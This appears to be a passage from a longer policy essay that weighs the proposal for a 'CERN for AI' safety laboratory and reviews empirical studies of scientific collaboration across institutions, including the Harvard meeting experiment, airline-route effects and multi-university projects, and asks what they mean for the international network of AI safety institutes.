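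The idea has gone furthest in Europe. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. CFG's *CERN for AI* then made a fuller case, arguing that no single European country can afford the investment needed to compete in large general-purpose models. On safety, it argues that making such models reliable is an unsolved scientific problem that Europe cannot leave to foreign companies or regulation.

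CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends organising the institution like ARPA, the American defence research agency, rather than like CERN. ARPA gives its programme managers wide freedom to start projects and to stop those that fail. CFG would add protections for safety and democratic accountability.

The histories support part of this case, since they show that governments can run a laboratory together for 70 years and that it can do work none of them could have paid for alone. CERN's success depended on annual contributions set by formula, a professional staff at one site and a goal that the members shared. A laboratory meant to make European companies competitive, protect national security and make AI safe would have three goals, and its members would probably rank them differently.

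Agreeing on a site and a treaty also takes time. CERN's members took more than six years to decide on their second large accelerator after its design was finished. Germany cannot yet say which city will host its own national AI institute, and a European laboratory would have many more bidders. Adams solved this problem by building where the equipment already was. For AI, this would mean starting from one of Europe's existing supercomputing centres, even if that disappointed the other candidates.

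### Does AI safety need one large machine?

CERN exists because particle physics at the highest energies needs a complete collider, and countries can't do the same work with separate parts of one. Most AI safety research is easier to divide. The joint tests used models that anybody could download, and each institute could run them on rented computers. The Alignment Project supported 60 teams with £27 million, roughly a fortieth of what CERN's members pay in a year.

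Some questions may still need a very large facility. To find out how a dangerous tendency develops while a company trains one of the most capable models, researchers would have to watch such training or do it themselves. Few governments could afford such training alone, so the comparison with CERN is fair for this kind of research. But the computers would become outdated much faster than an accelerator. CERN still uses a 1959 accelerator to supply particles to its newer ones, while AI chips fall behind within a few years. The LHC's experimenters bought their computers as late as they could because they expected prices to fall. A joint AI laboratory should likewise rent its computing, or buy it late and replace it often, instead of spending most of its budget on one building full of chips.

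Training such models would also make the laboratory one more developer of powerful AI. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would help companies and hostile governments build the systems the laboratory was worried about, but if it kept its best work secret, members would have to decide who could see it. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes strict protection for the most sensitive research and a more open level for partnerships with companies. This is sensible, but it gives up the openness that made CERN easy to share. The members would have the same arguments over access that the International Network's members have now, with much more money at stake.

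The other difficulty is that AI companies own the most capable models and know the most about how they were trained, whereas particle physicists had no commercial rivals with better accelerators. Safety researchers need that knowledge, and a company will hesitate to give it to a laboratory that is also building a competing product. Halden is a better precedent, because companies and regulators both paid for its research and used the results. But nuclear companies needed the tests because they had to show regulators that their fuel was safe. AI companies have less need for a shared laboratory unless governments require similar proof from them.

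*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. It holds that the versions of a CERN for AI that would improve safety, such as one that paused development and merged all the companies, are unrealistic. It proposes that governments instead agree on a treaty with limits that no developer may cross, and then create inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

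A laboratory cannot make anyone act on its findings, but inspectors need reliable methods. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban needed them too, and seismologists had already spent almost 20 years preparing them. Governments that wanted a treaty would have a reason to pay for the research first.

Even supporters admit that the plans are far from ready. Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and contributed to CFG's second report, writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the interests of companies and governments.

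Governments could start with something closer to Halden: a secure laboratory where companies bring unreleased models and several institutes test them side by side. The members would decide every three years whether to continue. Governments would have to share the cost of keeping the laboratory open as well as the cost of the tests. If each institute in the International Network gave a tenth of the budget that CSIS estimated for it in 2024, the laboratory would have very roughly $15 million a year. That could pay for a small permanent staff and a good deal of testing, but not for training a leading model. The laboratory would also need the consent of the United States.

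## Statistical studies and experiments on research across institutions

Nobody can be sure how CERN or the influenza network would have fared under other rules, because each has only one history. Economists and sociologists have instead compared hundreds of research projects, or thousands of pairs of scientists. The main difficulty is that able scientists tend to choose each other and might have done equally well apart. The more convincing studies therefore use events the scientists did not control, such as a random draw or a new airline route.

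### Ninety minutes in the same room

Late in 2011 Harvard University invited medical researchers to apply for $50,000 grants to find new uses for advanced imaging. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that the researchers and the administrators built into the application process. Every application had to include at least one person who had attended one of three evening meetings, where participants were randomly assigned to one of four rooms.

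Each room held 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half of them stood beside posters describing their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people from different rooms could easily look each other up, but they had not had the same chance to talk as people who shared a room.

Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 later applied for a grant together (about one in 350), compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms (about one in 600). The researchers estimate that sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application by 75 per cent. They assigned the rooms at random, so talent and old friendships should have been about equally common in both groups.

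The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. At the lower rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so the result depends on roughly eight extra pairs. Boudreau and his colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 112 per cent. But in their simplest comparison the effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so a 95 per cent interval from it would include zero.

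The meetings seem to have helped only people who already shared a subject. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology, compared with nine of the 33 other pairs. Among pairs from different clinical areas, the rate of joint applications was about 0.14 per cent whether or not they had shared a room. The groups are small, so the difference could be partly luck. The result is still a little surprising, since meetings might seem most useful to people who would never otherwise have heard of each other.

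Having worked together before mattered far more than the meeting. About 40 of the pairs had already published together, and six of those (around 15 per cent) applied together. These earlier partnerships were not randomly assigned, so the figure reflects both the value of having worked together and whatever first brought the two people together.

Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as other applications. The experiment therefore suggests that meetings create partnerships, but not that these partnerships are better than the ones researchers would have formed anyway. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that attending a meeting takes an evening away from research, and they leave open whether such events make science more productive.

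### What the same scientists published later

A joint application shows only that scientists plan to work together. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the publications of the scientists from the same experiment for six years. Electronic badges had recorded who interacted with whom in the rooms, so the researchers could distinguish people who had talked from people who had only been in the same place. The data covered 15,817 pairs of scientists.

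The study found that pairs who talked and had some interests in common went on to write 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote 0.98 fewer. Here, a person's field means their training and department, and their interests are the topics they currently work on. For example, a neurologist and an oncologist might both study ageing. They understand each other well enough to talk, but each knows things the other doesn't.

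Scientists from the same field also cited each other less after talking, by a factor of about three to seven compared with pairs from more distant fields who had not talked. Lane and her colleagues interpret this as competition. Two people who discover they are working on the same problem may become more reluctant to give each other credit.

Fewer than one pair in 500 had applied for a grant together, so the figures for joint papers are hard to take literally as averages, and their direction is more useful than their size. They also complicate the earlier finding that people from the same clinical area were the most likely to apply together. Familiarity may make it easier to start a project within a four-week deadline, while a mix of shared and separate knowledge matters more over several years.

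The same might be true of the AI institutes. Two teams that both test models for cyberattack skills could meet and quickly produce a plan, but either one might eventually learn more from a partner that tests fraud by AI agents.

### Cheaper flights and joint papers

Random assignment is rare in studies that extend beyond a single university, so other researchers look for events that change the cost of working together for reasons unrelated to science. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) used the expansion of Southwest Airlines, an American low-cost carrier. When Southwest opened a route, average fares between the two airports fell by 17 to 19 per cent and passenger numbers rose by more than half.

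The researchers started with a directory of more than 20,000 chemists at American universities and selected 758 pairs who worked at least 200 miles apart, wrote at least one paper together and gained a Southwest route between 1994 and 2011. They compared how each pair's output changed when its route opened with the change over the same years for pairs whose routes opened later. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything permanent about a pair, such as a long friendship, and of anything that affected all chemists in a given year, such as the spread of email.

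After the route opened, the number of joint papers rose by about two-thirds (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 110 per cent). The average pair wrote only about one joint paper every nine years, so the increase was a small number of papers per pair.

Southwest may have chosen growing cities whose universities were growing too, in which case collaboration might have increased without the flights. To check for this, Catalini and colleagues looked at the year before each route opened and found no significant increase. They also gave the pairs false opening dates and again found no significant effect. They then examined 171 pairs whose routes Southwest abandoned within two years. Joint papers did not increase among these pairs, as one would expect if the flights were the cause, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost half.

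The timing also leaves some doubt about the effect of cheap flights. Joint papers increased by about 60 per cent in the year a route opened, but chemistry journals typically took three to ten months to publish a paper after receiving it, and the research had to be done before that. Cheap flights may have helped scientists finish work they had already started, and some of the increase may have had another cause.

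The effect appears in other subjects, but its size varies widely. Among 431 pairs of mathematicians, joint papers rose by about 28 per cent. In a broader analysis of nearly a million papers, collaboration between newly connected regions rose by about 64 per cent in biology, 27 per cent in engineering and 15 per cent in physics. In chemistry it rose by only 17 per cent, much less than in the analysis of individual pairs. It seems fairly safe to conclude that easier travel increases collaboration, but not that the increase is two-thirds.

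The researchers explain their results with a model of a scientist who has an idea of quality *q* and must choose a partner. With a local partner, the project succeeds with probability *p* and the scientist puts in effort *e*, so the expected gain is

*pqe* − *αe*²/2,

where *α* sets the cost of effort. The best choice of effort gives a gain of (*pq*)²/2*α*. With a distant partner and no travel, the same effort costs twice as much, and the best possible gain is half as large. The scientist will then prefer the distant partner only if that person raises the chance of success by at least 41 per cent, because *p* must grow by a factor of √2 to make up the loss.

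Travel reduces the extra burden of effort but costs money. In the model, the benefit of cheaper travel grows with the fourth power of *q*, so an idea twice as good benefits 16 times as much. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements. But the data agree with the prediction that cheap travel mainly helps the best projects, because the chemists wrote more highly cited and more novel joint papers after the routes opened. Strong scientists in weaker departments gained the most. Women did not seem to benefit, which the model does not explain.

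### Projects spread over several universities

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to course slides from Stanford (2009), these were information technology projects from 2001 to 2003, and the lead researchers filled in questionnaires about how they had worked and what they had achieved.

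Projects with more universities reported fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. They also did less to coordinate their work, though they presumably needed to do more. Cummings and Kiesler found that this lack of coordination statistically accounted for the difference in results. Clearly dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were particularly associated with better results.

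An earlier study by the same two researchers reached a similar conclusion from 62 projects first funded in 1998 and 1999. Its abstract is in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Projects that involved more universities did worse, though meeting in person made up for part of the loss. Projects that involved more disciplines did about as well as the rest, so distance apparently caused more trouble than differences in discipline.

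Some of the difficulty comes from distance. Cummings (2010), in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, cites earlier findings that people who work apart have fewer informal conversations, know less about what their partners are doing, and suffer more delays and misunderstandings. The Stanford slides describe a comparison at two software organisations, where changes to a program took longer when the developers worked at several sites. This is one of the closer parallels to the AI institutes, since much of their joint work is also software.

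Institutions' rules cause other difficulties. In an essay on how science is organised, Cummings and Kiesler describe a project in which one university needed equipment that its partner owned, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented the partner from moving it. They also mention partners with different teaching calendars, and cases in which only one of the universities requires a technology transfer office to evaluate intellectual property. Between government institutes, rules on secrecy and access to models probably cause more trouble than any of these.

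The essay also gives an example of dividing responsibility. John Sulston, who directed a large British laboratory in the Human Genome Project, recalled that "at first everyone did everything". His laboratory soon found it faster and more accurate to hire people with different skills and give each group its own part of the work.

This evidence is weaker on causes than the experiment at Harvard or the study of flights. Nobody randomly assigned projects to one university or several. The funder may have accepted harder projects from larger groups, or researchers may have added universities to win the grant. Lead researchers may also report too few results because they know less about what partners elsewhere have achieved. A clear division of work could be a sign of an easy project, since a task that splits neatly is easier to manage.

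Cummings and Kiesler later found, in a 2008 paper, that people who had worked together before had less trouble with distance and with differences between disciplines. This fits the high rate of joint applications among earlier co-authors at Harvard. The finding also suggests that a network could start new partners on a small project, so that they make their mistakes before the work becomes urgent.

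### Why papers from two universities do better

Despite the harm that spreading a project over several universities can do, *Multi-University Research Teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) found that the resulting papers tended to be better. The study covered 4.2 million papers by researchers at 662 American universities between 1975 and 2005. By the end of that period, almost a third of science and engineering papers had authors at more than one of these universities, four times the share at the start.

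They measured impact by how often a paper received more citations than average. In science and engineering, 32.7 per cent of papers written within a single university did so. Papers written across two universities were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do so in science and engineering, and 5.8 points more likely in the social sciences. The comparison allows for differences in subject, year of publication and team size.

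The gain was concentrated among the leading universities. When both universities were in the top 5 per cent, the gain in science and engineering was 6.2 points. Among universities outside the top 20 per cent, two-university papers did slightly worse than single-university papers. When a leading university worked with a weaker one, the paper's impact usually fell between what the two achieved alone, but closer to the stronger partner's level.

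Selection could reconcile the two studies. Working with somebody in another city is harder, so scientists may do it only for their more promising ideas. Suppose an ordinary local paper has a 33 per cent chance of above-average citations and a promising idea has a 45 per cent chance. If working across two universities lowers that chance by 5 points, 40 per cent of the joint papers will succeed. That is 7 points more than for local papers, even though distance reduced each joint paper's chance of success.

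The two studies also counted different things. A survey of grants can include a project that collapsed because its partners stopped answering each other's messages, but such a project may never produce a paper to cite. The comparison of citations covered only papers from exactly two universities, whereas many large grants involve more. Adding one partner with the right skills may be worth the extra coordination, while adding a fifth may mostly create more coordination work. That would fit the theory that coordination gets harder as a group grows because the number of links increases faster than the number of members.

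Selection is probably not the whole explanation. When flights became cheaper, chemists produced more highly cited papers with distant partners, so some good ideas had apparently gone unpursued because it was too expensive for the right people to meet. Citations may also slightly overstate the quality of joint work, because a paper with authors in two places is likely to reach colleagues in both.

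In the same study, Jones and colleagues found that universities in the top 5 per cent took part in about 60 per cent of the two-university papers in science and engineering. These universities worked with one another 14 per cent more often than chance would predict, and 19 per cent less often with universities outside the top 20 per cent. This preference had grown over time. A research network that leaves its members free to choose partners may therefore end up with the strongest working together and the rest learning little from them.

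### Four ways to organise a collaboration

*The organization of scientific collaborations* (Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum, 2002) examines how large collaborations make decisions, which these statistics do not describe. The researchers used interviews with people who had taken part in 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences. They recorded features such as who led each collaboration, how formal its rules were and how it divided the work, then used a statistical method to group similar collaborations.

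This produced four types of collaboration. "Bureaucratic" collaborations had a clear hierarchy and written rules. "Leaderless" ones were also fairly formal but had no single scientific leader. "Non-specialised" ones had managers but fewer rules and a looser division of labour. "Participatory" ones, most of them in particle physics, had little formal hierarchy, and their members made many decisions together.

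The International Network does not fit neatly into any of these types. It appears to rely on consensus, which makes it look participatory, but particle physicists who work this way all need the same accelerator and mostly want the same result. The AI institutes have less reason to stay together. Their joint tests have been more formal, with named leaders for each strand.

The interviews are better evidence of how varied successful collaborations can be than of which type works best. Scientists choose a structure to suit their task, so comparing results would partly mean comparing tasks. People also tend to remember a project more kindly if it succeeded. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a network needs a secretariat and a rulebook before it can do useful work.

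### During and after a grant

Governments often pay researchers to form networks and then judge those networks when the funding ends, which may be too soon. In *Funding incentives, collaborative dynamics and scientific productivity* (2009), Defazio, Lockett and Wright followed 294 researchers in 39 EU-funded networks over 15 years. Funding was associated with more publications. Collaboration within the networks had no significant effect on the researchers' output during the grant, but a clear positive effect afterwards.

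One explanation is that researchers first team up to qualify for the money, learn to work together during the grant, and continue if they get on well. Following the same people for years helps to separate this effect from lasting differences in talent, which data from a single point in time could not do.

Another explanation is that once the money stops, only the partnerships that were already working have a reason to continue. Collaboration would then look more productive after the grant because the bad partnerships had ended, even if none of the good ones had improved. For a funder, longer grants make sense if partners improve with practice, but if the grant mainly reveals which partners suit each other, it would be better to make many short grants and renew the promising ones.

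A programme like the Alignment Project, whose grants normally last a year, could look disappointing when those grants end. To judge it fairly, evaluators would need to check three or four years later who was still working together.

### When governments cut scientists off

The studies so far are about what happens when collaboration becomes easier, but wars and political disputes have also made it harder, often too suddenly for scientists to prepare.

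After the First World War, scientists from the victorious countries excluded Germans and their wartime allies from international associations and conferences, in a boycott that lasted into the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effect by comparing scientists who had relied on the best research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. The war hurt both groups, but only the first lost its main source of ideas, so any extra decline in its work probably came from the loss of contact.

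After 1914, scientists who had depended on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Losing access to a few outstanding results thus seems to have mattered more than losing access to many good ones.

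The comparison would be misleading if the war had disrupted some fields more than others for reasons unrelated to foreign research, for example, because governments moved chemists into weapons work. The researchers could reduce this problem but not remove it. The boycott also came directly after the war, so it is hard to say how much harm the boycott did by itself.

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating whether scientists had hidden ties to foreign institutions, mainly in China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) studied the consequences of these investigations. It used publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 100,000 American scientists to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

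After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the comparison group, especially when highly cited papers counted for more. The decline was larger in fields with more NIH funding and more Chinese collaboration. The NIH investigated only a small fraction of these scientists, so much of the decline presumably came from others who grew cautious. In interviews, scientists said they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese colleagues.

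The comparison with other international collaborators controls for factors that made foreign work harder for everyone. It cannot fully control for the pandemic, because China's borders stayed closed for longer than most. The study also did not measure any thefts or leaks that the investigations prevented, so the loss of published research does not settle whether they were worthwhile.

The AI institutes faced a mixture of the two cases in 2026. When the United States restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, testers abroad very probably lost access to them but could still read the published research, whereas the boycotted scientists had lost contact with people and ideas. If the lesson about the top 1 per cent also applies to models, access to many older models would be a poor substitute for access to the newest. And if officials keep changing the rules, institutes may avoid planning joint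 work even in months when nothing forbids it.

### Government institutes are not universities

Most of these studies measure success by papers and citations, which miss an institute's confidential work. The missing results are unlikely to be a random sample, because institutes have the most reason to withhold their most dangerous findings. A study of their publications could conclude that two institutes barely work together even if they are close partners.

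Counting co-authors could also overstate collaboration. The report on the Network's exercise with AI agents lists more than 60 contributors. If a researcher counted every pair of names as a collaboration, 60 contributors would produce 1,770 collaborations, although many of these people may never have spoken to each other. Counting the pieces of software that two institutes both maintain, or the results that one has repeated for another, would be more informative. The institutes could keep such a count privately, even for secret work.

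The institutes also have less choice of partner, which puts them at a disadvantage. A chemist who flies to see a colleague has picked that colleague out of thousands. The ten members of the International Network came together through diplomacy, and each institute must find something useful to do with the other nine. They face the difficulties that Cummings and Kiesler describe without the careful selection that may explain the success of two-university papers. They can restore some of that selection by letting members choose which joint tests to enter, and they have roughly done this.

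Distance and borders probably make these difficulties greater. The chemists in the flight study worked in one country and were on average about 1,200 miles apart. London and Singapore are more than five times as far apart, and their working days overlap little. Institute staff may also need permission to travel or to show a colleague their results, which cheaper flights would not change.

The findings that seem most likely to carry over are those that do not depend on how academics earn promotion. People in any institution need to know who is responsible for what, and they work more easily with people they already know. The meetings and shared code that exposed the scoring faults in the Network's pilot test resemble what Cummings and Kiesler mean by passing on knowledge.

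The Network could test the effect of its meetings directly by assigning staff to rooms at random, as Harvard did, but it is probably too small to learn much from one attempt. With 60 people in four rooms, there would be 420 same-room pairs and 1,350 others. At Harvard's rates, about one pair in the first group and two in the second would start a joint project. The members would have to repeat the experiment over many meetings or measure a more common outcome, such as whether two people exchange test code within three months.
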